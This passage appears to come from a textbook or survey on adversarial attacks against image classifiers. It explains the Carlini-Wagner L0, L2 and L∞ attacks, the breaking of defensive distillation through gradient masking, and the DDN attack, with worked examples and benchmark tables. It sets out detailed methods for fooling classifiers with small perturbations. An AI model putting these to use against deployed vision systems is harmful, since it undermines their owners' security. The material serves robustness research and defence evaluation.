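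The gap reaches zero at c = 2 · 1.4/21 ≈ 0.133. For every larger c, the minimum stays at the same point on the boundary, (0.333, 0.633, 0.333), because moving further would lengthen δ without lowering f, which is already zero. At this point δ has an L2 size of 0.306, the exact minimum from the formula for linear classifiers.

Cross-entropy doesn't level off in this way, because the probability of B keeps rising beyond the boundary. With −log p(B) in place of f, the minimum lies on the boundary only at c ≈ 0.267. At c = 1 it has an L2 size of 0.55, nearly twice what is necessary, while the logit difference still gives 0.306. So an attack that uses the logit difference works with a much rougher choice of c.

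### Seven candidates for f

Carlini and Wagner compared seven functions on MNIST, using 1,000 random instances. For each function they tried 20 values of c per image and ran the optimiser for 10,000 steps at each value. These are the results for randomly chosen targets:

| Function to minimise | Success | Mean L2 size of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| Probability difference | 44% | 3.22 |
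| Smoothed probability difference | 44% | 3.47 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Rescaled logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Logit difference | 100% | 3.47 |
| Smoothed logit difference | 100% | 3.53 |

The means cover only successful attempts, so the 3.22 for the probability difference is not a better result than 3.47. The probability difference failed on more than half the attempts, presumably the harder ones. With the hardest target for each image, its success rate dropped to 18%, while the logit difference succeeded every time.

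Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to the shape of the softmax. They moved in a straight line from original images to adversarial examples and found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target class's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat around the original image and steep near the decision boundary.

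No single c works for both parts of that curve. Near the original image, the gradient is so small that c must be enormous for any move to reduce the misclassification term by more than it increases the distance term. Carlini and Wagner give an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large by the end, when the distance term has little effect. For the shortfall from 0.5, the average c found by the search was about a million. The gradient of the logits stays roughly the same along the whole path, so one value of c can work throughout.

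Carlini and Wagner apply this argument to cross-entropy too, where it fits less well. The derivative of −log pₜ with respect to the target's logit is pₜ − 1, which is close to −1 at the original image, so cross-entropy is not flat at the start. In the comparison, attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded, with perturbations about 25% longer than those from the logit difference. They still call it the worst of the seven objectives, although three of the others failed on about half the attempts.

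Many other attacks also use the logit difference. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor et al., 2025) lists it among the popular losses for attacks, alongside cross-entropy and a rescaled logit difference.

### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

An optimiser that changes δ without constraints may make a pixel brighter than white. The simplest remedy is to clip every pixel back into range after each step, but this can go wrong if the optimiser uses momentum, because clipping changes the image without correcting the momentum. Another option is to clip the image only inside f. The gradient of f is then zero for a pixel that has drifted far above 1, so f provides no signal to lower it, even though doing so would eventually help.

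Carlini and Wagner chose a change of variables. They give each pixel an unrestricted variable wᵢ and set

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives a valid pixel. A brightness of 0.6 corresponds to w = 0.20, while w = 3 gives 0.9975 and w = −3 gives 0.0025. The optimiser works on w, so it never has to check the range. A pixel close to black or white responds only weakly to changes in w, but its gradient doesn't vanish. For a completely black pixel, w would have to be minus infinity, so Carlini and Wagner scale by slightly more than ½ to avoid dividing by zero.

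The method of keeping pixels in the valid range made less difference than the choice of f. With the logit difference and random targets, the mean L2 size was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside f. Clipping after each step was therefore at least as good as tanh in this test, despite the concern about momentum. The main reason to use tanh is convenience, as it works with any optimiser.

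Carlini and Wagner used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step for each variable to the recent history of its gradients. Ordinary gradient descent, with or without momentum, found equally good adversarial examples but needed many more steps. After 1,000 steps, Adam was within 5% of its final result 92% of the time.

### Searching for c

If c is too small, the attack stops short of the boundary, as it did in the toy classifier with c = 0.1. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a modified binary search to find the smallest c at which the attack succeeds. In the toy classifier, a search between 0.1 and 0.2 would succeed at 0.15, fail at 0.125 and succeed at 0.1375, converging on 0.133.

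A large c can be a problem because of how the optimiser reaches the minimum, even though every value above 0.133 gave the toy classifier the same minimum. At the original image, δ and the gradient of the distance term are both zero, so the first steps depend on f alone. Suppose c = 10 and ordinary gradient descent takes steps of 0.01 times the gradient. The first step takes the toy image to (0.2, 0.7, 0.3), where g is −0.7 and the L2 size is 0.458. Now f is zero, and the distance term shrinks δ by 2% per step. After 20 more steps, the size is 0.306.

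The toy classifier recovers because its boundary is flat, so shrinking δ leads straight back to the nearest point. A deep network's boundary is curved, so the direction that lowers f fastest at the start may lead to a part of the boundary far from the nearest adversarial example, and shrinking δ from there may end in a local minimum. A smaller c gives the distance term more influence on the path the optimization takes.

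Carlini and Wagner measured this on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. It always succeeded when c was above 1, but it found larger perturbations. The smallest successful c was not always the best, but its result was within 5% of the best c's result in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98% of cases.

### Margin and rounding

An image exactly on the boundary is a fragile adversarial example. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that a slight further change may restore the original label. The attack has a setting for this, the confidence margin κ, which replaces the zero in f:

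f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

Now f keeps falling until the target leads every other class by κ. With κ = 0.7, the toy attack has to reach g = −0.7, which requires a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.458 instead of 0.306. The smallest c that achieves this rises to 0.2.

The longer perturbation is more likely to fool other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half the training data, and tested whether adversarial examples made for one also fooled the other. The share that fooled the other network rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

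Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they wanted the smallest perturbation, but other researchers may not, so published distances are hard to compare. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran the L2 attack on an MNIST network and got perturbations with an average L2 size of about 3, against 1.76 in the original paper. The network assigned the wrong label with an average confidence above 99%. The smallest perturbation would end near the decision boundary, where two classes tie and neither can have a probability above 50%. Xu and colleagues therefore almost certainly used a positive κ, which would account for at least some of the extra distance.

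Image files store each brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. The attack optimises without this restriction and rounds afterwards. Rounding hardly matters for FGSM with ε = 0.1, which shifts pixels by about 25 levels. But a perturbation with an L2 size of 0.33, the average for random targets on CIFAR-10, changes the 3,072 colour values by only about 1.5 levels each if they all change equally, and rounding can alter each of them by up to half a level. When rounding made the attack fail, Carlini and Wagner used a greedy search to change one value at a time until it worked again. The search never failed, and their success rates count only images with valid whole-number values.

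### The L0 attack

The number of changed pixels jumps from one whole number to the next, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. The L0 attack uses the L2 attack as a tool for finding pixels that it can do without:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free to change. At first this is the whole image.
2. For each free pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of f at the adversarial example. The size of the product estimates how much the pixel contributed to lowering f.
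3. Freeze the pixel that contributed least at its original value, and go back to step 1.
4. When the L2 attack fails, return the last adversarial example it found.

In the toy classifier, the first L2 solution is (−0.267, 0.133, −0.067), and the changes to pixels 1, 2 and 3 lower the gap by 1.07, 0.27 and 0.07. Pixel 3 contributes least, so the attack freezes it. The next solution changes pixel 1 by −0.28 and pixel 2 by 0.14. Pixel 2 now contributes less, so the attack freezes it too. Pixel 1 alone then falls by 0.35, to 0.25. This is the one-pixel optimum, whereas JSMA blackened two pixels.

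JSMA starts with an empty set of changed pixels and adds to it, while this attack starts with all the pixels in the set and removes them. It uses a complete adversarial example to choose each pixel to freeze, then recalculates the remaining changes. It is still greedy, since it never unfreezes a pixel, and Carlini and Wagner don't claim that the final set is the smallest possible. When they froze the pixel with the smallest change instead of using the gradient as in step 2, the attack changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

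Each run of the L2 attack starts from the previous solution, which saves a lot of time because freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution only slightly. The L0 attack also sets c more simply, starting at a very low value such as 0.0001 and doubling it until the L2 attack succeeds.

### The L∞ attack

The gradient of the L∞ size is not useful because the size depends only on the largest change. A penalty on it affects one pixel and does not limit the others. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49. The optimiser lowers the first, and in the same step f may push the second up to 0.51. In the next step, the optimiser lowers the second and f may push the first back up. The search can alternate like this without making progress.

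Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ:

c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

The attack now penalises the changes to both pixels in the example as long as they are above τ, so the optimiser lowers them together. The threshold τ starts at 1. If the optimiser finishes with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs the optimiser again from that solution. Otherwise, the attack stops. It finds c by doubling, as the L0 attack does.

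The toy classifier's true L∞ minimum is 0.2. After 15 reductions, τ is 0.206, and a solution below it still exists. After 16, τ is 0.185, which is below the minimum, so the search stops. The perturbation in the last successful image has an L∞ size between 0.200 and 0.206.

### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, against networks with accuracies of 99.5% and 80%. They chose targets in three ways: a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class for each image, and the hardest. They regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every target and keeping the closest result, so they did not write a separate one.

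For the gradient-sign attacks they searched over ε and kept the smallest value that worked. Any successful perturbation counted, however large. These are the averages for random targets, with success rates where they were below 100%:

| Attack | Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | L0 | 16 | 13 |
| JSMA with probabilities | L0 | 45 | 110 |
| JSMA with logits | L0 | 56 | 58 |
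| Carlini-Wagner L2 | L2 | 1.76 | 0.33 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | L∞ | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| BIM | L∞ | 0.19 | 0.014 |
| FGSM | L∞ | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) |

Carlini-Wagner's advantage is largest in L0, where JSMA changed about three times as many pixels as Carlini-Wagner on MNIST and at least four times as many on CIFAR-10. In L2, the comparison was with DeepFool. Because DeepFool can't target a chosen class, the fairest comparison uses Carlini-Wagner's results for the easiest target classes. DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.36 and 0.17 for Carlini-Wagner.

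FGSM searches along only one line, so it failed on more than half of the MNIST attempts even when ε could be chosen freely. For the hardest targets, it never succeeded on MNIST and succeeded on 1% of CIFAR-10 images.

Most of that weakness disappears when the gradient-sign attack takes many steps, as in BIM, and the more complex L∞ attack is only a small improvement on it. BIM reached every target on both datasets, with perturbations 19% larger than those of the L∞ attack on MNIST and 8% larger on CIFAR-10. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, BIM's perturbations were smaller (0.0078 against 0.0092), which contradicts the paper's claim that its attacks were never worse than earlier ones.

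On ImageNet they attacked Inception v3 with 1,000 images that it had classified correctly:

| Attack | Measure | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| BIM | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
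| FGSM | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.064 (2%) | none succeeded |

The 410 pixels changed for a random target are under 0.5% of the photograph, while 16 pixels are 2% of an MNIST digit. JSMA is missing from the table because its pair search requires too much computation. Carlini and Wagner describe their L0 attack as the first published one that can make a classifier assign chosen classes on ImageNet.

The L∞ distances are close to 0.004, or one brightness level, the smallest change an image file can store. Carlini and Wagner say that flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel was enough to produce any label they wanted. Their averages support this for untargeted attacks, but a random target took about 1.5 levels on average, and the least likely class took about 2.5.

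Carlini and Wagner also ran their attacks on a completely black image, as Papernot and colleagues had done with JSMA. None of the resulting images was recognisable as a digit, so the network can evidently assign a digit's label to an image that doesn't resemble one. JSMA had produced recognisable digits for some targets, perhaps partly because of how it searches.

### Distance from the true minimum

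For very small networks, researchers can check how close the attack comes to the smallest perturbation that causes misclassification. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. They started from a Carlini-Wagner example and used binary search to find the minimum distance to within 0.001.

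Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 97%. They took ten digits and tried all nine wrong labels for each. In L∞, the program finished on 38 of the 90 cases. For those cases, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042, the true minimum averaged 0.038, and the average improvement per case was 11.6%. The finished cases were probably the easier ones, since the attack's average over all 90 was 0.063. On a second network, trained on adversarial examples, the program finished on 81 cases and the average improvement was again 11.6%.

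Some gaps were much larger than the averages. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than what the attack found, because gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum.

Carlini and Wagner anticipated this problem and proposed random restarts. Their attack can pick several random starting points, no further from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far, and run the optimiser from each. The results from the small network cast doubt on this remedy. A small first step towards the true minimum was enough for gradient descent to reach it, but random first steps made little difference, because few of the many possible directions in a 784-pixel image lead towards the minimum.

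### The cost

Carlini and Wagner reported that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, and 10 times slower than BIM. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than their own optimised version of JSMA. They chose not to publish exact times because only some of their programs attacked hundreds of images at once, but no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

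Xu and colleagues did publish times, in seconds per image on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The target in these runs was the class after the correct one, except for BIM, which is untargeted:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 20.6 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 51.2 | 225 | 211 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 68.8 | 367 | 608 |
| JSMA | 0.8 | 8.4 | – |
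| BIM | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Here the L∞ attack took over 1,000 times as long as BIM, compared with about 10 times in the original paper. Part of the difference must arise because Carlini and Wagner ran BIM repeatedly to find the smallest ε, which takes much longer than a single run at a fixed ε. The L2 attack was by far the fastest of the three, probably because it was the only one whose original program handled many images in parallel. It reached the target on 90% of the ImageNet photographs, below its earlier 100%, though on a different network.

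Much of the attack's computing time goes to repeating the optimisation for each value of c. The comparison of the seven functions took up to 200,000 steps per image (20 values of c with 10,000 steps each), while BIM needs ten steps for ε = 8. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attack programs, suggests fixing c to save time. But a fixed c will be too small for some images, so the attack will fail on them, and larger than necessary for others. DDN later avoided repeating the optimisation for different values of c by eliminating c.

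The L∞ attack performs worst when computation is limited. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared over 100 attack programs and allowed each one 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. The Carlini-Wagner attacks had to run for fewer steps than usual to stay within this limit. On CIFAR-10, the L∞ version was among the five worst L∞ attacks, with a success rate of 86%. It scored 62.5 on a scale where 100 means matching the best result of all the attacks on every image, while FGSM scored 62.9 and BIM 94.6. Because the attack has to search for c and τ as well as δ, 2,000 passes is a tight limit, and the score doesn't show how small a perturbation it could find with unlimited time.

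## Defensive distillation: a defence that stopped some attacks and not others

Defensive distillation is a training method intended to make neural networks resistant to adversarial examples. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* and reported that it cut JSMA's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner's three attacks succeeded against distilled networks for every target tried. The distilled networks still had adversarial examples, which the earlier attacks had missed for reasons that had little to do with robustness.

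### Training at a high temperature

Distillation began as a way of compressing networks. A large network labels the training images with its output probabilities, and a smaller network learns from those labels. The defensive version keeps both networks the same size and relies on a softmax with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. The toy classifier has logits of 0.7 for A and −0.7 for B, which give A a probability of 0.80 at T = 1 but about 0.50 at T = 100.

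The training has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the usual labels at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at T, and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, also at T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

Papernot and colleagues had two reasons to expect defensive distillation to help. First, soft labels might keep the network from overfitting its training images. A badly written 7 might get a soft label of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1, whereas the ordinary label pushes the network towards complete confidence in 7. Second, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes every derivative of the probabilities smaller, which should make the output less sensitive to small changes in the pixels. The finished network runs at temperature 1, but they expected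 the low sensitivity to persist because the weights stay the same. They added that this needed further formal analysis.

### The original results

The main test used JSMA on 100 images from each dataset, with all nine wrong classes as targets and a limit of 112 changed values. These are the success rates at some of the temperatures they tried:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
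| T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. At T = 20 it went from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

The row for T = 1 is a control. That network also learned from a teacher's probabilities, but JSMA still succeeded about nine times in ten, so it was the temperature that stopped the attack rather than the extra information in the soft labels.

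Gradient measurements also seemed to support the defence. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, only 8 of the 10,000 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰. After distillation at temperature T = 100, 7,908 did. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother around the images. But they computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and has no positive number smaller than about 10⁻⁴⁵. The attack therefore had practically no gradient to use for most images.

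The other measurement, the average share of pixels that JSMA changed on MNIST, rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. JSMA was limited to changing 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image, so the higher figure probably reflects mainly that limit. It is a poor measure of how far away the nearest adversarial example was.

JSMA was the only attack in the paper. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that the defence might be vulnerable to others, including FGSM, though they thought it would probably help against them too. They also saw no clear way for an attacker to exploit knowledge of the defence. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, then tried FGSM on all 10,000 MNIST test digits. With ε = 0.3, it fooled the ordinary network on 88.03% of them and the network distilled at T = 100 on fewer than 1.5%.

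### Logits about a hundred times larger

The argument about smaller derivatives depends on fixed logits, but training at a high temperature changes them. For the toy classifier to give A a probability of 0.80 at T = 100, its logits must be 70 and −70 instead of 0.7 and −0.7. Carlini and Wagner found the same effect in an MNIST network. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100.

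When the temperature goes back to 1, the logits stay large. The toy classifier now gives B a probability of about 10⁻⁶¹, which a 32-bit program rounds to zero. The probability of A rounds to 1 and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, so FGSM leaves the image unchanged. But multiplying both logits by 100 doesn't move the boundary between A and B. The nearest adversarial example is still 0.2 away in L∞ and 0.306 in L2.

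Carlini and Wagner attribute the failure of three attacks to this rounding: the 2013 attack of Szegedy and colleagues, known as L-BFGS after its optimiser; DeepFool; and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities. Papernot and colleagues had used that version of JSMA against their distilled networks, although their own paper on the attack recommended logits.

Whether L-BFGS works depends as much on how the loss is computed as on the network. Cross-entropy stays steep when the target's probability is tiny, so a program that computes the loss directly from the logits would keep a usable gradient, but one that first rounds that probability to zero loses it. Carlini and Wagner got L-BFGS working again by replacing cross-entropy with the logit difference. They note that dividing the logits by T before the softmax would also have worked.

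The logit version of JSMA avoids the softmax, so rounding can't explain why it also failed. Carlini and Wagner blame the equal weight it gives to every class, a weakness that Combey and colleagues later addressed. For example, the attack rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if it also raises the least likely class's logit by 15. Carlini and Wagner argue that larger logits make this weakness worse.

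Distillation must also have changed the logits relative to one another, perhaps most for the unlikely classes. If it had only multiplied all the logits by 100, the score of every pixel pair would have risen by the same factor of 10,000, and JSMA would have chosen the same pixels as before.

FGSM's failure is even harder to explain. Its gradients vanish for the same reason as L-BFGS's, and in the toy classifier, dividing the logits by 100 would restore the attack completely. Carlini and Wagner write that on real distilled networks the defence still worked after this division, and that they could not explain why. They give no figures and cite Papernot and McDaniel, whose short report doesn't mention dividing the logits.

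### A repaired JSMA

The first successful attack on the defence was a modified JSMA. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used the gradient of the probabilities but first divided the logits by T so the softmax no longer saturated. They also made two changes they call minor. They scored pixels by α − β instead of the product, and they changed one pixel at a time.

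On a network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of images, compared with 0.45% for the original attack, and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, since they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network harder to fool.

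### The Carlini-Wagner attacks on distilled networks

The three attacks from their second paper needed no changes, because they use the logit difference, which never passes through the softmax, and search for a suitable c. Multiplying the toy classifier's logits by 100 only changes the final c from 0.133 to about 0.00133.

Against networks distilled at T = 100, all three attacks succeeded on 100% of attempts. These are the average sizes for random targets:

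| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. This fits their MNIST results better than their CIFAR-10 results, where the L2 and L∞ sizes of the perturbations grew by about 80%. With only one distilled and one undistilled network, it is hard to know whether distillation caused the increase or the two training runs differed. The perturbations were still tiny. An L2 size of 0.60, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by less than three brightness levels out of 255.

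The MNIST results in L∞ also show that FGSM failed because of a weakness in the attack. Even for the hardest target classes, the distilled network had adversarial examples at an average L∞ distance of 0.25, below the budget of 0.3 that Papernot and McDaniel had allowed FGSM.

If a higher temperature made networks more robust, the distance to adversarial examples should grow with it. To check this, Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, as in the original paper. For their L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and average distance was −0.05, effectively zero.

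### Attacking without the distilled network's gradients

An attacker can also avoid using the defended network's gradients by making adversarial examples on an ordinary network and hoping that they transfer. Carlini and Wagner did this using their L2 attack with a high confidence margin κ. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at κ = 20, but transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one reached 100% only at κ = 40.

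A larger margin requires a larger perturbation, so distillation did make transfer somewhat harder. But the transfer test broke the defence without using any information from inside the distilled network, and Carlini and Wagner recommend it for new defences. They reason that a robust model has to stop transfer, since otherwise an attacker could create adversarial examples on an easier model. A defence that fails the test is vulnerable, but passing it shows only that those particular examples didn't transfer.

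Papernot and McDaniel, with other researchers, found a similar way around their own defence. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attacker trains an undefended substitute to imitate the target model and attacks the substitute. The resulting examples also fooled a distilled network that had resisted direct attack. The paper introduced the term gradient masking for defences of this type. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) concludes that examples transferred from a substitute can defeat any defence that hides gradients without correcting the model's underlying errors.

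The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), is a decision-based attack, so it needs neither gradients nor a substitute model. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label is still wrong. On distilled networks, where FGSM failed, the median L2 size of its perturbations was 1.81 on MNIST and 0.20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.68 and 0.13 on ordinary networks.

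These results resemble Carlini and Wagner's, with a small increase on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10. Masked gradients can't explain the CIFAR-10 increase, because the Boundary Attack uses only predicted labels. Distillation may have added a little real robustness on CIFAR-10, though far less than the original success rates suggested.

### Why a second attack had not helped

By the time Carlini and Wagner published their three attacks, Papernot and McDaniel had reported that the defence stopped both JSMA and FGSM. Both attacks took their gradients through the saturated softmax, so the FGSM result was much weaker confirmation than the differences between the attacks suggested. Testing DeepFool or L-BFGS as well would have added a third distance measure, L2, but the defence would still have wrongly appeared to work.

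The L-BFGS experiment shows most clearly that the objective made the difference. With the same optimiser and network, the attack failed with cross-entropy and worked with the logit difference. Using logits was not enough by itself, however, because the logit version of JSMA also failed. Brendel and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they write that the earlier attacks recover almost completely once applied to the logits.

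Carlini and Wagner advise researchers whose defence stops an attack to find out why. In the original paper on defensive distillation, the thousands of images with gradients too small for the computer to represent properly were already a strong clue.

### A revised version of the defence

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) agreed that transfer and optimisation attacks could evade the original method, and that it had destroyed the gradients that FGSM and JSMA rely on instead of reducing the model's errors. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds a class for outliers.

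The first network now supplies a measure of its own uncertainty. It processes each training image 20 times, with a random selection of neurons switched off each time, and the variance of its logits across the 20 passes gives an uncertainty σ. The second network then trains on labels that split the probability between the correct class and the outlier class:

- correct class: 1 − α · σ/σₘₐₓ
- outlier class: α · σ/σₘₐₓ

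Here σₘₐₓ is the highest uncertainty of any training image, and α is a weight set to 0.9. The most uncertain digit therefore gets a label of 0.1 for its correct class and 0.9 for the outlier class. An extra term in the training loss is meant to protect against very small perturbations.

On MNIST, the revised network was 97.28% accurate, compared with 98.41% for an ordinary one, and it labelled fewer than 1% of unaltered digits as outliers. Papernot and McDaniel counted an attack as stopped if the network gave the correct digit or the outlier class. By that standard, the network stopped a large share of the gradient-based and JSMA examples with an L2 size below 4. Attacks transferred from other networks did about as well as direct attacks, which suggests that the revised defence masks gradients less than the original did.

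They call the evaluation preliminary, and it covers only one small network. They also report that their version of Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack could still evade the defence when κ was between 2 and 2.5. An attacker can choose κ, so even this narrow range is a usable weakness.

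## The decoupled direction and norm attack: small L2 perturbations in few steps

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack is slow mainly because it has to search for the constant c. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the attack on MNIST and plotted the best c it found for each image. The values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, so a c that suits one image is a poor guess for the next. The best values were often higher on networks trained to resist attacks.

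Rony and colleagues wanted an attack fast enough for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples at every training step. Their decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN) is a white-box, minimum-norm attack for L2, with targeted and untargeted versions. Unlike Carlini-Wagner, it has no constant c to balance perturbation size against misclassification. Instead, each step uses the gradient to update the perturbation's direction, then shortens the perturbation if the current example is already adversarial and lengthens it otherwise.

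### A sphere with a changing radius

A fixed-budget attack that steps outside its L2 limit can return to the nearest permitted image by shortening δ. A minimum-norm attack can't make a similar correction, because the misclassified images form a region of unknown shape and no formula gives the nearest point in it. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a penalty, which needs the weight c.

DDN instead keeps the perturbation on a sphere around the original image and changes the radius ε as it goes. It starts with δ = 0 and ε = 1, then repeats these steps for a fixed number of rounds:

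1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image and rescale it to length α. Add it to δ to raise the loss for the correct class or, in a targeted attack, subtract it to lower the loss for the target.
2. If the current image is already adversarial, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale δ to length ε.
4. Clip the pixels of x + δ to the permitted range and round them to the 256 levels of an image file.

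At the end, the attack returns the adversarial image closest to the original. Step 2 uses the network's label for the image before the gradient step, so each round needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The step length α falls from 1 to 0.01 along a cosine curve, slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. While α is much larger than the radius, the perturbation points in almost the same direction as the latest gradient. Near the end, if the radius is about 0.3, a step can turn the perturbation by only a degree or two.

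### Turning and shrinking

Rescaling in step 3 cancels any change the gradient step made to the length of δ. Only the part of the step perpendicular to δ still has an effect, turning δ towards a direction where the loss is higher.

The toy classifier shows why this helps. Suppose the current perturbation darkens only the first pixel, by 0.35, which is just enough to give label B. If DDN shortened it by 5% without changing its direction, the gap would be 0.07 and the label would go back to A. With α = 0.1, DDN first adds the gradient step (−0.087, 0.044, −0.022). Rescaling the sum to the shorter length, 0.3325, gives (−0.330, 0.033, −0.016), and the gap is −0.004, so the label is still B.

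Once δ reaches the nearest point on the boundary, the gradient points the same way as δ. The step then has no component perpendicular to δ, so only the radius changes.

When the attack starts from the original toy image, δ points in the right direction from the first round, because a linear classifier has the same gradient direction everywhere. The attack then only has to find the best radius, which is 0.3055. The example ignores clipping, which would matter only while the radius is above about 0.7.

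| Round | Radius | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0500 | B |
| 2 | 0.9975 | B |
| 25 | 0.3066 | B |
| 26 | 0.2913 | A |
| 27 | 0.3058 | B |
| 28 | 0.2905 | A |
| 29 | 0.3051 | A |
| 30 | 0.3203 | B |

The original image has label A, so the first round increases the radius to 1.05. Each later round shrinks it, and by round 25 it is 1.05 × 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.307. Round 26 shrinks it too far, and the radius then moves back and forth across the boundary.

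A shrinking round followed by a growing one multiplies the radius by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.9975. So each time the attack returns to the far side of the boundary, it is 0.25% closer to the original than the last time, until the radius is too small to reach that side, as in round 29. This drift lets the attack get much closer to the optimum than its 5% steps suggest. In the example, round 27 is within about 0.1% of the optimum.

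### Choosing γ

Rony and colleagues derived γ from the way files store images. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image is one level in one pixel, which has an L2 size of 1/255. A change of just under 1.5 levels rounds to one level, so the attack can find this smallest change if its radius can fall below 1.5/255, or about 0.0059. If all K rounds shrink the radius, it ends at (1 − γ)ᴷ, which gives

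γ > 1 − (1.5/255)^(1/K)

For K = 100, the right-hand side is 0.0501. Rony and colleagues used 0.05, which misses the target very slightly because 0.95¹⁰⁰ is 0.00592.

The same γ also lets the radius grow quickly when an image needs a large perturbation. The largest possible L2 change to an MNIST digit is 28, which the radius can reach in 69 rounds of growth. In most cases, though, the radius has to shrink. Typical perturbations on CIFAR-10 are about 0.13 in size, and DDN uses about 40 of its 100 rounds to shrink the radius to that size.

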